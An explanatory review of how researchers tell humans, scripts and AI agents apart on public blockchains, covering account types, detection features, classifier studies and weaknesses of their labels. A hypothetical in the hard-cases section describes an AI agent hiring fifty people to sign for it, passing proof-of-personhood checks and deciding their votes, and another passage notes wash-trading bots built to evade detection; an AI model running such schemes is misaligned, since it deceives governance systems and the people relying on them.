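# Telling AI agents apart from humans in open economic systems

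## Deciding what to ask about an account

People, scripts and AI agents all trade, pay and collect rewards on public blockchains, and nothing in those systems requires them to declare which they are. Researchers, companies and public authorities try to tell them apart by examining an account's past behavior, asking for proof that a person is present, or tracing an agent to whoever is responsible for it. These methods answer different questions, and the answers are easy to confuse. It is best to settle on the question before judging an account or someone else's finding about it.

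### Ledgers, accounts and transactions

A public ledger, or blockchain, is a shared record of transactions. *SoK* (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI agents on blockchains, describes a system in which every participant keeps a copy of the record, the network agrees on each update by a fixed procedure, and participants don't have to trust a central authority. Ethereum is a large, well-studied example.

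*Ethereum accounts*, a page of the Ethereum project's documentation, distinguishes two kinds of account. An externally owned account is controlled by whoever holds its private key, a secret number. Software generates the key at random and derives the account's address from it. This is free and requires no registrar, so a short script can make thousands of accounts. A contract account holds a smart contract, a program stored on the ledger that runs when a transaction reaches it. It has no private key and cannot start a transaction. Every transaction starts from an externally owned account, so the question of whether a human or an AI agent is in control applies to that kind. People often call an externally owned account a wallet, though strictly a wallet is the application used to access it.

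A transaction is an instruction signed with the private key. The companion page *Transactions* lists its contents: the sender's and recipient's addresses, the signature, a running count of the sender's transactions, the amount, optional data for a contract, and three fee settings. No field records who or what decided to send it, and the signature proves only that somebody or something used the key. The same page describes an externally owned account as "managed by a human", but *Ethereum accounts* is more exact in saying "controlled by anyone with the private keys", since software can hold a key as easily as a person can.

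The sender pays a fee for the computing work that a transaction requires, which Ethereum measures in units of gas. A simple transfer uses 21,000 units. At a base price of 190 gwei a unit (a gwei is a billionth of an ether, Ethereum's currency) plus a tip of 10 gwei a unit, the fee is 200 × 21,000 = 4,200,000 gwei, or 0.0042 ether. The network destroys the base portion, 0.00399 ether, and the validator who processes the transaction keeps the tip, 0.00021 ether. The sender or the sender's software chooses the fee settings, so they serve as clues to automation.

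Much of the activity on these ledgers passes through exchanges. A centralized exchange is a company that swaps ordinary money for tokens and back. A decentralized exchange is a set of smart contracts that lets accounts trade tokens directly. In an airdrop, a project gives away tokens, often to accounts that used its service before a certain date. If the project gives out tokens per account, anyone who prepared many accounts in advance gets more.

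### Bots, agents and the people behind them

A bot is software that sends transactions without a person approving each one, whether or not it uses AI. In *Detecting Financial Bots on the Ethereum Blockchain*, Niedermayer, Saggese and Haslhofer (2024) apply the word to the account itself. They classify an externally owned account as a bot if a program has compiled and sent at least one transaction from it without human oversight, and as human otherwise. One automated transaction therefore makes an account a bot permanently, even if its owner signs all the others by hand. This rule gives clear labels, but it puts a person who once scheduled a payment in the same class as a program that trades around the clock.

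An AI agent is a bot that uses an AI model, usually a large language model, to choose its actions as it works toward a goal. In *SoK*, a survey of the security of financial agents, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) define such an agent by four conditions: it keeps assets or payment credentials over time, plans and executes transactions independently, needs no human approval for each one, and deals with outside systems such as exchanges or other agents. They exclude co-pilot systems (tools that wait for a person's confirmation), programmatic traders (trading programs that follow fixed rules) and advisory agents (chatbots that can only advise). They also grade autonomy from level 0 to level 3. At level 0, the software recommends and people act. At level 1, its execution is limited to pre-approved transaction types. At level 2, it can execute transactions broadly under periodic review, and at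 level 3, people set only goals and constraints.

The operator is the person or organisation that runs an account or an agent. The principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for, and whom others can hold accountable. The two can differ, as when a firm hosts a trading agent for a customer. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, holds that the legal principal remains a human or an institution however much of the work the software does. Sybil accounts are multiple accounts that one operator presents as independent participants. Plenty of people keep two accounts for ordinary reasons, so the term applies only when the operator pretends the accounts are independent.

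*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) argues that a wallet does not make an AI agent autonomous, although projects that build wallets for agents often claim that it does. The paper distinguishes "intelligence autonomy", a system's capacity to act on its own perception and learning instead of a fixed program, from "execution autonomy", its resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown. A wallet adds to neither. It automates payments, so the agent can pay without waiting for a person's approval, but software can also do this through centralized financial systems. The operator can still switch off the server on which the agent runs.

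Real independence would take much more. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes an agent that receives income in a wallet it controls and spends it on model use, computing, storage and transaction fees, keeping a reserve for bad periods. Some services already accept cryptocurrency for model access and computing. Such an agent could also copy itself. In one arrangement, each copy keeps its own wallet and all its revenue, and the developer neither controls the copies nor profits from them. In another, all the copies use a single wallet that the developer set up, so one account would represent many agents. On the ledger, a payment from any of these agents looks like a payment from a product that its maker can quickly shut down.

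### Five separate questions

With these terms in place, the vague question "is this account a human or an AI?" breaks into five.

- Is the account automated? Somebody who studies congestion or the speed of trading needs to know this, and may not care about anything else.
- Does an AI model choose its actions? This matters to people who study how models behave with money, and to anyone who worries that one widely used model might move many accounts the same way at once.
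- Does one operator run several accounts? A project that shares out tokens or votes by the account has to ask.
- Is there a unique person behind it, meaning a living person who has not already taken part through another account? The same project may prefer this question, because it can put it to the participant directly and need not infer the answer from behavior.
- Who answers for it? A victim of fraud, a court or a trading partner usually wants a name, and can do without knowing whether software pressed the button.

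Early work tended to conflate some of these questions. Zwang, Somin and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Bot Activity in the Ethereum Blockchain Network*, observed that anyone can open new wallets for free, that single entities therefore control many of them, and that this makes Ethereum a breeding ground for bots. The inference is reasonable because running five hundred accounts by hand is tedious, but a patient person can run twenty by hand, and a bot can run just one. The labels that Niedermayer and colleagues use can cause similar confusion. Their "human" label means that the account has sent no automated transactions. It doesn't show whether exactly one person controls the account, so it can't be used to identify unique people.

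Whether an AI runs the account is the hardest question to answer from the ledger. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) describes how toolkits now let agents manage wallets and use existing blockchains much as humans or other programs do. An agent's transfer therefore has the same fields as anyone else's.

### Five hard cases

Some quite ordinary arrangements give a mixed set of answers.

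| Case | Automated? | AI model chooses? | One operator, several accounts? | Unique person behind it? | Who answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person using a trading bot | Yes | Not if the rules are fixed | Possibly | A person, perhaps with other accounts | That person |
| Scheduled weekly purchase | Yes | No | Possibly | A person, perhaps with other accounts | The account's owner |
| Agent whose owner approves each payment | No | It proposes, the owner decides | Possibly | A person, perhaps with other accounts | The owner |
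| Exchange's payout wallet | Yes | No | Yes, but without pretence | No, a company | The company |
| Person paid to click for an agent | No | Yes, at one remove | Depends on who counts as the operator | Yes, if the worker takes part only once | Open to dispute |

In *Demystifying Solana Bots*, Xie (2026) studied 586 code repositories and 200 bot addresses on Solana, another public ledger, where bot-related trades on decentralized exchanges exceeded 250 million dollars a day in January 2026. Solana bots are typically programs that run outside the ledger and build and submit transactions to it. A person may well have picked the token and set the price limits, so labeling the account simply human or non-human would hide either the automation or the person whose money and judgment are at stake. Gong classifies software by what it can do. A simple script may count as a financial agent if it has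 authority over a wallet and can move assets, whereas a highly autonomous customer-service bot that cannot create obligations does not.

Whether an account that makes scheduled purchases is automated depends on whether its owner confirms each one, which the transaction record doesn't show. Ledger, a maker of hardware wallets (devices that keep a private key off the internet), gives this example of an instruction to an agent: "Every Friday, swap $200 of my USDC into BTC". USDC is a token that tracks the dollar, and BTC is bitcoin. A plain script with access to the key could carry that out for years after a single decision by the owner. In Ledger's version, the agent drafts the swap each week and queues it until the owner confirms on the device. Only the script's account counts as automated, but an analyst looking for regular purchases would probably flag both, because the amount and weekday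 are the same.

Accounts whose owners confirm every transaction are harder to classify than they seem. SiliconANGLE's *Ledger launches Agent Stack to keep AI agents away from crypto keys* (2026) reports that agents using Ledger's Agent Stack toolkit, released in July 2026, can read balances and draft transactions but cannot move funds until a human approves the transaction on the hardware. Strictly, then, this software is not a bot, and so not an AI agent either, although its maker calls it one. Mao and colleagues would classify it as a co-pilot system. Yet a model may have chosen the asset, the timing and the amount. An owner who reads each proposal and rejects half of them is making the choices, while one who approves forty a day without looking has in effect left them to the model. The signature is the same in both cases, so it shows that a person was present but not how much that person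 decided.

Gong's emphasis on who answers for an account is most useful for a payout wallet, the account from which a centralized exchange sends customers their withdrawals. Niedermayer and colleagues class exchange accounts as bots, including the hot wallets that handle daily operations, the deposit wallets that manage users' funds and the funding wallets that supply other accounts with money for gas. One company runs all of an exchange's accounts, but they are not Sybil accounts because the company does not pass them off as separate participants. The payout wallet does not represent one person, and money belonging to thousands of people may leave through it. An airdrop that pays per person should exclude it, but a fraud investigator may find it useful because there is a company to contact.

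In the last case, the reverse of the trading bot, a person signs and software chooses. On RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task*, a marketplace with more than 787,000 profiles, AI agents can hire people for tasks in the physical world. If an agent hired someone there to open an account and sign whatever it asked, a person would make every transaction, at hours when people are normally active. The worker could also pass a proof-of-personhood check, which tests that a living person has enrolled only once. If the agent hired fifty such people and they all followed its instructions, every check for a unique person would be correct, but the agent would decide all fifty votes in any vote among their accounts.

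In this arrangement, the marketplace has the best evidence of the agent's role. According to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), RentAHuman accepts tasks through a direct connection for agents, a programming interface and an ordinary web page, and each route leaves its own prefix in the requester's identifier. The prefix adds to what the ledger holds, but it shows only the route, since a person can write a script that posts tasks and an agent can operate a browser. Responsibility for the result is also open to dispute, because the worker held the key but the agent's principal, if anyone can find one, gave the order.

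### Counting a detector's errors

Once the question is chosen, we can count a detector's mistakes. Suppose the question is only whether an account is automated, and that of 1,000 accounts, 100 are bots and people operate the other 900 by hand. The base rate, the share of examined accounts that are of the kind sought, is 10 percent. A detector flags 125 accounts, 80 of them bots and 45 operated by people.

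Recall is the share of the accounts sought that the detector flags (80 of 100, or 80 percent). Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are correctly flagged (80 of 125, or 64 percent). The false-positive rate is the share of innocent accounts that the detector flags (45 of 900, or 5 percent). A vendor could truthfully advertise that the tool flags only one innocent account in twenty, but a customer who acted on every flag would be wrong more than a third of the time.

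The same detector, with the same 125 flags, scores differently if the question is whether an AI model chooses the account's actions. If 10 of the 100 bots are AI agents and the detector caught 8 of them, recall is still 80 percent. But precision drops to 8 of 125, or 6.4 percent, and the false-positive rate rises to 117 of 990, or about 12 percent, because flagged ordinary scripts now count as errors even though no account behaved differently. A precision figure therefore means little unless one knows which question the people who labelled the test accounts were answering.

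## Detecting automation from ledger records

Researchers who look for automation in ledger records mostly follow one procedure. They collect accounts that they take to be automated or human-run, called the ground truth, and turn each account's history into numbers, called features. They then train a classifier, a program that learns from the labelled examples which numbers go with which label, and test it on labelled accounts left out of the training. These methods test for automation, but they do not show whether the software uses an AI model.

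### Labelling the accounts

The earliest detectors did not use labeled data. Zwang and colleagues measured the minutes between each Ethereum wallet's consecutive transactions and counted how often each gap occurred across all wallets. The counts mostly followed a power law, a smooth curve on which short gaps are common and long ones rare. Pauses in e-mail traffic follow the same kind of curve. A few gaps were far too common to fit it. Gaps of 24 hours and its multiples stood out in every week the team sampled, and many came from mining pools, groups that shared the work of producing blocks and divided the reward. A gap of 1,032 minutes, about 17 hours, stood out only on 18 May 2018, among wallets that were collecting an airdrop.

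Zwang and colleagues attributed these gaps to bots, partly because the transactions behind them often shared an amount or a destination as well. This reasoning works for groups of wallets that act in sync, but a single bot with an irregular schedule would not stand out from the curve. The team also had no wallets known to belong to bots or humans, so it could not measure how often the method was wrong. *Characterizing EOSIO Blockchain* (2020) applied explicit rules to a different ledger. It shortlisted accounts that had each created more than 30 others, looked for similar behavior, and flagged 351,560 bot-like accounts, 28.37 percent of the platform's total. This method also finds groups and would miss a bot that runs alone.

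In the early benchmark study, Niedermayer and colleagues set out to replace such rules with a trained classifier. They took 100,000 Ethereum blocks (batches of transactions added to the ledger together) from 9 to 24 September 2022 and labelled the 270 externally owned accounts that had sent a transaction in the last two blocks. Two annotators independently marked each account as bot or human, using information on the web, data from indexing services, and their own summary statistics and graphs. A third annotator settled the 31 disagreements, and the final labels were 137 bots and 133 humans.

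The annotators agreed on 239 of 270 accounts, or 88.5 percent. Since the two classes are nearly equal in size, two people labelling at random would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.885 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.77, conventionally called substantial agreement.

Annotators can agree on a wrong label, and the definition of a bot makes the labels hard to check. A single automated transaction makes an account a bot, but the annotators had to judge from the overall pattern. An account with 500 transactions signed by hand and one sent by a script would be a bot under this definition, but the annotators would almost certainly have labeled it human.

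Hand labelling is slow, so researchers also use labels from other sources. To distinguish types of bot, Niedermayer and colleagues ran MEV-inspect, a program that detects transactions made to profit from maximal extractable value (MEV), the money someone can make by adding, removing or reordering transactions within a block. The program supplied 111 accounts for each of three types. Arbitrage bots exploit price differences between exchanges, sandwich bots buy just before another trader's purchase and sell just after it, and liquidation bots repay other people's loans in return for their collateral at a discount. A classifier trained on these labels can at best reproduce the program's rules.

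Other labels come from lists compiled for another purpose. *Modeling Decisions in Blockchain Analytics* (Bartnicki and Chudziak, 2026) uses accounts tagged as arbitrage bots on Dune, a site for querying ledger data. It takes its "organic" users and Sybil accounts from a list that the Hop Protocol project drew up for an airdrop. The paper describes the organic users as verified humans, but the airdrop investigation was meant to exclude rings of accounts farming rewards, and an honest participant who ran one script could easily have passed it.

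A label's name can also imply more than its source supports. *Population-Calibrated Graph Screening* (Korolev, 2026) describes a commercial screening system with a class called "ai_agent", which has 89,499 labels in its training data. An audit traced all 10,007 Ethereum test accounts in this class to a recorded label. The largest sources were public tags such as exchange routers, MEV bots and vault strategies. An account can have any of these tags without using an AI model, and a router is normally a contract, which cannot start a transaction. The audit confirms where the labels came from, but a customer who saw only the class name would think the system had found AI agents.

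Automated accounts are harder to label than criminal ones because nobody publishes an official list of accounts that software controls. *StableAML* (Juvinski, Li and Brini, 2026), which applied the same procedure to suspicious Ethereum wallets, could draw on United States sanctions lists and disclosures by security firms.

### Turning a history into numbers

Niedermayer and colleagues compute 83 features for each account. Most describe outgoing transactions, because the holder controls those, while anyone can send tokens to an account. A couple need no transaction history, such as the number of zeros at the start of the address. Some operators generate keys until they find an address with many leading zeros, because it makes certain contract calls cheaper. The most informative features describe what hours an account is active, how often it transacts and what it pays in fees.

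People sleep, so the times of an account's transactions help to tell a person from a script that runs all day. *Blockchain is Watching You* (2020) showed that transaction times on Ethereum reveal the owner's daily routine, and that accounts whose owners live in different time zones have visibly different profiles. Its purpose was to link accounts that belong to the same person, not to detect automation.

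Entropy is a standard measure of how widely an account's activity spreads over the day. If p is the share of transactions that fall in a given hour of the day, the entropy in bits is the sum of −p × log₂ p over all 24 hours. It is zero if every transaction falls in the same hour and highest if every hour has an equal share.

Suppose account A sends one transaction every hour, day and night, while account B sends one an hour from 9:00 to 16:00 each day. Each hour holds 1/24 of A's activity, so its entropy is log₂ 24 = 4.58 bits, the highest possible. B's activity is spread evenly over eight hours, so its entropy is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Niedermayer and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give 3.18 and 2.08 for the same accounts, so entropy figures from different studies can be compared only when they are in the same units.

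Entropy does not depend on which hours are busy. Suppose account C sends one transaction every three hours around the clock. Like B, it uses eight hours evenly and scores 3 bits, although no person would get up at midnight, 3:00 and 6:00 every night to make a payment. The two accounts differ in their longest pause, which is 17 hours for B (from 16:00 to 9:00) and three hours for C.

| Account | Activity | Entropy of the hours | Longest gap | Entropy of the gaps |
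|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Every hour, day and night | 4.58 bits | 1 hour | 0 bits |
| B | Every hour from 9:00 to 16:00 | 3 bits | 17 hours | 0.54 bits |
| C | Every three hours, day and night | 3 bits | 3 hours | 0 bits |

Niedermayer and colleagues devised a feature for this, which they call sleepiness. They split the transaction history into two-day stretches, find the longest gap between transactions in each, and average the results. A two-day stretch always contains at least one complete night, wherever the person lives, whereas single days could split a night between them.

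The last column of the table measures the variety of the pauses between transactions. Bartnicki and Chudziak use a version of this, sorting the pauses into 16 lengths from "same block" to more than 30 days. A high value suggests a person, because people are irregular, whereas a high entropy of the hours suggests software. Both measures appear in the literature as entropy of timing. They found a small difference, with a median of 3.33 for organic users and 3.17 for both MEV bots and Sybil accounts. Real bots are evidently much less regular than A and C, perhaps because many of them react to market events.

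None of these measures works well for an account with few transactions. Eight transactions can fall in at most eight different hours, so a bot that has acted eight times cannot score above 3 bits. B might also be run by a script scheduled for office hours, and an account shared by people working in London and Singapore could look automated.

Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, tested a measure of daily rhythm on x402, a protocol through which software pays for web services in dollar-backed tokens. The measure, called amplitude, is 0 for an account that is equally active all day and 2 for one that is active in only one hour of the day. Account A would score 0 and account B about 1.66. Among payers with at least 50 payments, the median amplitude was 0.79 for those who bought from publicly advertised services, 0.12 for those in groups of linked accounts,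 and 0.08 for those whose money provably went in circles.

The amplitude separated the first group from the last with an AUC of 0.85, meaning that a randomly chosen payer from the first group would have a higher amplitude than one from the last about 85 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Against the linked accounts, the AUC was 0.78. The comparison is not between people and bots, because the protocol exists for automated payments, and an agent that pays only when its user wants something will be quiet while the user sleeps. Ling and colleagues point out that automation, regular timing and high volume largely stop being signs of fakery where the genuine customers are software.

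Transaction frequency is a simpler clue. A very high count points to software, because sending transactions by hand takes time and attention, but a low count shows very little. *Demystifying Solana Bots* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that accounts of a single Solana bot service had sent between 5 and 6,742,370 transactions in a month, and the upper figure is about two and a half per second. Being active only briefly is not a sign of a bot either. In the x402 data, about 73 percent of all payers were active on just one day, compared with only about 2 percent of payers in the circular and linked groups.

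Fees differ because paying more can get a transaction processed sooner. Most people accept the fee their wallet suggests, while a trading bot competing for an opportunity may offer far more. Programs also set the gas limit, the most computing work a transaction may use, to suit a complicated operation. In the data that Niedermayer and colleagues collected, liquidation bots stood out for their unusually high gas limits.

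People also like round amounts. Someone swapping tokens types 0.5 or 100, whereas a program that calculates the best trade may arrive at 0.48731926. Niedermayer and colleagues call an amount round if every digit after the seventh significant one is zero, and compute the ratio of round to other amounts. On exchange websites, the user types one amount and the site works out the other, so the team looked only at the fields a person would fill in. They also test the amounts against Benford's law, which predicts that in many natural collections of numbers about 30 percent begin with 1 and fewer than 5 percent with 9. Neither test is reliable when a script follows a fixed instruction. A weekly purchase of exactly 200 dollars is as round as anything a person would type, and an agent may legitimately pay the same tiny price for each of a thousand requests.

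### Training and testing the classifier

The best-known model that Niedermayer and colleagues trained is a random forest of 400 decision trees. Each tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the longest gap is below five hours, built from a random selection of the accounts and features. The trees vote on how to classify each account. The team tested the forest with 20-fold cross-validation. They divided the 270 accounts into 20 groups, trained on 19 and tested on the remaining one, and repeated this until every group had served as the test.

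The average accuracy was 0.83 (confidence interval 0.77 to 0.88), with precision of 0.87 (0.77 to 0.97) and recall of 0.77 (0.68 to 0.86). The forest found about 105 of the 137 bots and wrongly flagged about 16 of the 133 humans. Labeling every account a bot would have been right only 51 percent of the time, so the features help tell bots from humans. The intervals are wide because the sample has only 270 accounts, and precision would be lower in a population where bots are rarer. Two other methods based on decision trees did equally well within the margin of error.

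The forest's 83 percent should also be compared with the 88.5 percent of accounts on which the two annotators agreed. A model trained on their decisions can hardly be expected to do much better than that, and a higher score might mean only that it had reproduced the annotators' habits.

The team used SHAP values, which estimate how far each feature moves a particular prediction, to see what drives the forest's decisions. The five most influential features were the entropy of the hours, the number of outgoing transactions per block, the frequency of transactions between the account's first and last, the highest gas price it paid, and sleepiness. High entropy, many transactions, high gas prices and short rests all moved the prediction toward "bot". Frequency had a less consistent effect, pushing some very slow accounts toward "bot" as well as some very fast ones. Round amounts were not among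 the top five features.

A second experiment suggests that bots run by centralized exchanges are easy to find. The team used an algorithm to sort unlabelled accounts into 30 groups by similarity, then checked where the 270 labelled accounts fell. On average, 82.6 percent of the accounts in a group belonged to its majority class. That figure somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because the average group held only nine labelled accounts and small groups are often uniform by chance. But two large groups, of 55 and 28 accounts, consisted almost entirely of centralized exchange accounts and together contained more than half of all the bots in the sample. Much of the study's bot detection may therefore consist of recognizing exchange accounts, which have a very distinctive pattern and whose owners are often known.

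Distinguishing between types of bot was harder. Using MEV-inspect labels for arbitrage, liquidation and sandwich bots, plus a fourth class for other accounts, the random forest classified 77 percent of accounts correctly. It correctly classified 93 percent of liquidation bots but only 68 percent of sandwich bots, many of which it misclassified as arbitrage bots or ordinary accounts.

### Detectors published since

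Zheng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Does My Transaction Fail?*, separated bots from people on Solana to study failed transactions. They labelled 200 randomly chosen accounts by hand, 96 as human and 104 as bots, and trained a random forest on features based on the number of an account's transactions and the gaps between them. They then applied it to 12.7 million accounts, accepting a label only if the model gave it a probability above 0.9. This identified 803,136 accounts as bots and 1,359,772 as human, and left the other 83 percent "unknown".

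When the team checked 194 of the labelled accounts, they found six mistakes, for an accuracy of 96.91 percent. The mistakes were people who had traded rapidly on one day and bots that acted rarely but steadily. The accuracy is much higher than in the Ethereum result, but it covers only accounts about which the model was confident, and leaving out hard cases can raise accuracy. In the sampled days, the human accounts sent about 2.3 transactions each on average and the bots about 966. Because most of the human accounts were nearly inactive, the result is little evidence of whether the model could identify a person who trades every day.

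Bartnicki and Chudziak's study is the largest direct successor on Ethereum. It covers 15,813 accounts (9,790 organic users, 3,710 MEV bots and 2,313 Sybil accounts), each with at least ten transactions. They worried that earlier models had relied on shortcuts. If a tool labels accounts as arbitrage bots because they trade on a certain exchange, a model can identify them by that exchange alone, without learning how bots behave. Similarly, buying digital art on OpenSea is such a strong sign of a human user that a model might need no other evidence. They therefore deleted all interactions with the most revealing contracts, which made up 21.8 percent of the activity.

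XGBoost, a tree-based method, reached an accuracy of 0.87 on the remaining data. Labelling every user organic would have scored 0.62, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 0.83 on the evenly balanced 2022 sample. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.81 across the three classes. XGBoost recognised 93 percent of the organic users but fewer than 59 percent of the Sybil accounts, which are made to look like ordinary users.

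Bartnicki and Chudziak also tried transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models, on the theory that a transaction history resembles a text. The best one did worse, at 0.82. In the transformer they examined further, shuffling the transactions hardly changed the result. How often an account does each thing seems to matter much more than the order in which it does them. In StableAML, too, methods based on decision trees beat more elaborate neural networks. Bartnicki and Chudziak did not test whether a bot could escape detection by adding random delays, and they expect clever operators to try it.

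Even a well-trained detector can look good or bad depending on the test accounts. Korolev built eight types of simulated adversary, let them transact, and used a detector to score their addresses. When the simulation started from the 100 addresses the detector already rated highest, it appeared to catch all eight types. When the simulation started from random addresses, none of the eight scored clearly above the background, so the apparent success had come from the choice of starting addresses.

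### How varied bots are

Bots do not all behave alike, so a single picture of "bot behavior" may be unreliable for detecting them. Zheng, Chen and colleagues studied Solana bots through both the software that people publish and the accounts that use such software. On the code-sharing site GitHub, they narrowed thousands of candidates down to 586 repositories that contained Solana bots, which they sorted into 15 categories. The largest were bots that place and manage orders (137 repositories) and bots that buy newly launched tokens within moments of their release (134). Most bots connected to the ledger, collected data, analysed it, planned and then traded, though some types did little or no planning.

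Another 21 repositories were for wash trading, which creates fake activity to make a token look popular. Wash-trading bots may randomise the timing and size of their orders and spread them over several accounts to resemble ordinary traders. Bartnicki and Chudziak leave evasion for future work, but people already share code designed for it, and the detectors' features include both timing and amounts.

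The team took the 100 top-ranked addresses from each of two bot services, Trojan and SolanaMevBot, and collected their 44,118,825 transactions from October 2025. They described each address by how often and how much it transacted, how often its transactions succeeded, what it paid in fees, and how many kinds of token it handled. An algorithm then grouped similar addresses without a preset number of groups. It found four clusters, and 42 addresses fit none of them.

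| Cluster, by main activity | Addresses | Average rate per day | Average share of transactions that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage across several exchanges | 33 | about 2,800 | 7 percent |
| Arbitrage on a few specialised exchanges | 11 | about 117,500 | 10.5 percent |
| Arbitrage through services that search for the best route | 12 | about 39,500 | 92 percent |
| Trading on the token-launch platform Pump.fun | 102 | about 85 | 99.5 percent |

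The fastest cluster sends more than a thousand times as many transactions as the slowest. A threshold that catches the arbitrage bots would miss the largest group, and a model trained on the largest group would be poor at recognizing arbitrage bots. Patterns also shift over time. When the team repeated the exercise with addresses from February 2026, 20 of the 100 SolanaMevBot addresses fell into the Pump.fun cluster, compared with 6 in October, and another 33 fit no cluster.

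The study had no human comparison group, so it shows how varied bots are but not whether any of the four clusters behaves differently from people. This matters most for the Pump.fun cluster, the largest, whose addresses fail on about 0.5 percent of their transactions. In the earlier Solana study, *Why Does My Transaction Fail?*, the failure rate was 58 percent for accounts labelled as bots and 6 percent for those labelled human. By this measure, the Pump.fun cluster is closer to the accounts labelled human.

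Humans may direct some of the activity in this cluster. Trojan works through the messaging app Telegram, and all 96 of its addresses that fell into any cluster fell into this one. So did all 100 addresses that the team later took from Axiom, a trading service that runs in a web browser. Both services can trade automatically, but customers can also choose a token and press a button to trade. The list identifies the tool an account used, but a person may still have approved the trades.

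### Weaknesses of the labels

All the accuracy figures above measure agreement with the labels, and the people who made the labels often used the same features as the model. For the study of failed transactions, Zheng, Wan and colleagues labelled their 200 accounts by examining the frequency, number and spacing of transactions, the contracts they called and any involvement in casino games. The model then received the frequency, number and spacing as inputs. If the annotators believed that an account active at four in the morning must be a bot, the model would learn to label such accounts as bots, and the test would score those labels as correct. The researchers later checked the 194 accounts by inspecting them again, which has the same problem.

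Niedermayer and colleagues' labels are somewhat better supported, because their annotators also searched the web, where an exchange or a project may have identified an address as its own. But the annotators also used statistics and graphs of the account's behavior, and the published agreement figure doesn't show how many labels came from each kind of evidence. Labels for obscure accounts, which nobody has written about, would depend on the statistics and graphs alone, and those are the accounts for which people would most want a detector.

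Samples of this kind over-represent busy accounts too. An account that sent 10,000 transactions over the 100,000 blocks had roughly an 18 percent chance of appearing in the last two, while one that sent 10 had a chance of one in 5,000. Slightly over half of the labelled accounts in the study are bots, but that share applies only to accounts transacting in those two blocks, which cover about half a minute, and not to Ethereum accounts in general. Niedermayer and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend labelling more blocks. The Solana bot addresses are also skewed toward busy accounts because they came from rankings of the most successful users, and Bartnicki and Chudziak left out every account with fewer than ten transactions. Applying one of these detectors to the holders of a new token, most of whom have made three or four transactions, means using it on accounts unlike nearly all of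 those it was trained on.

Finally, the researchers in these studies never asked account owners whether a person had approved the transactions. They could get better labels by running bots on their own accounts and recruiting volunteers to sign everything by hand and disclose their addresses. This would cost more than labelling accounts from their records, and volunteers may not behave like ordinary traders, but the labels would not depend on the behavior that the detector is meant to classify.

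## Telling AI agents from scripts and from people who direct them

Detecting every automated account would not by itself separate AI agents from fixed scripts, or show whether an agent acted on its own schedule or because a person had just told it to. Researchers have looked for these differences in how language models trade, when they act and how they use websites. Website use provides by far the clearest evidence, but almost none of it is recorded on a ledger.

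### What the signed record leaves out

Suppose three accounts each swap 200 USDC for ether at 10 a.m. One owner pressed a button, another used a script that ran on a timer, and the third used a language model that read the news and decided to buy. The ledger doesn't show these differences because they all arose before the transactions were signed. The model's instructions, the articles it read, the options it rejected and its written reasoning stay on the operator's computer or with the company that runs the model. If the owner had typed "buy now" to the agent, that message would stay there too.

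An agent could put an explanation in the transaction's optional data field, but a person or a script could write the same thing. Registering as an agent is little better as evidence. ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard, lets operators record an agent's identity on the ledger as a token. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) covers the first 10,000 such agents, of which 7,856 had a token but no link to a file describing the agent. When there is a link, the details of how the agent operates are in the file, not on the ledger. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) compared registrations on several ledgers and classed only 0.9 percent as genuine.

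### Whether trading choices give a model away

A ledger shows what an account bought, when and at what price, so a distinctive way of trading might identify a language model. Laboratory markets are a good place to look for such a pattern because the experimenters know which traders are people.

*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) compares 19 all-human markets with markets of 20 copies of one language model. Over 30 rounds, participants traded an asset worth exactly 14 units. The average price differed from that value by about 21 units (root mean square) in the human markets, 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 5 for GPT-3.5, the least accurate of the six models. The models also varied less in strategy than people did. An analyst looking for AI agents might therefore look for accounts that price assets unusually accurately and behave alike.

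Results from newer models make that a poor rule. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) repeated a 2008 experiment in which six participants forecast the price of an asset worth 60 and their forecasts determined its price. People had produced bubbles, with prices above 300 for at least three periods in a row, in five of six markets. Of the 15 language models, five produced bubbles, three kept the price at or very near 60, and seven produced no bubbles but made biased forecasts. Qwen3-14B came fairly close to the human results, but its bubbles took about 7 periods to peak and 9 to lose half their height, compared with 16 and 3 for people.

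A model's style also depended on the other participants in the market. When all six were copies of Gemini-3-Flash, every forecast was exactly 60. Saxena and colleagues then placed one copy of Gemini in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B, which chases rising prices. Gemini started at 60, soon began predicting what the others would predict, and made the price swings larger. A profile built from an account's trades in one market could therefore fail in another.

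The operator can also change the style. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) found that language-model traders shared two well-known human habits: they expected recent price trends to continue, and they tended to sell assets that had risen and keep those that had fallen (the disposition effect). Changing the prompt made particular habits stronger or weaker. The researchers identified the habits by scoring the agents' written reasoning, which someone reading a ledger would not have.

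AI agents and people can also get similar results by behaving differently. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes a bargaining game with 216 people in which language models achieved 62 percent of the available surplus and people 59 percent, although GPT-4o's trading strategy was very different from theirs. An analyst who saw every offer might be able to use that difference to tell them apart, but a ledger normally records only completed trades.

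These experiments compare groups that received the same instructions. In an open market, accounts differ in wealth, goals and information, and outside observers don't know what each trader is trying to do. A cautious account might be run by a cautious person, a model with a cautious prompt, or a script with a low limit.

### Measuring how regular an account is

Timing is easier than trading style to compare between accounts. One common measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's actions divided by the average gap. It has no units, so an account that acts every minute and one that acts every day can have the same score. The gaps in this table are in minutes.

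| Account | Gaps between actions | Average gap | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent on a four-hour timer that slips a little | Alternately 235 and 245 | 240 | 5 | 0.02 |
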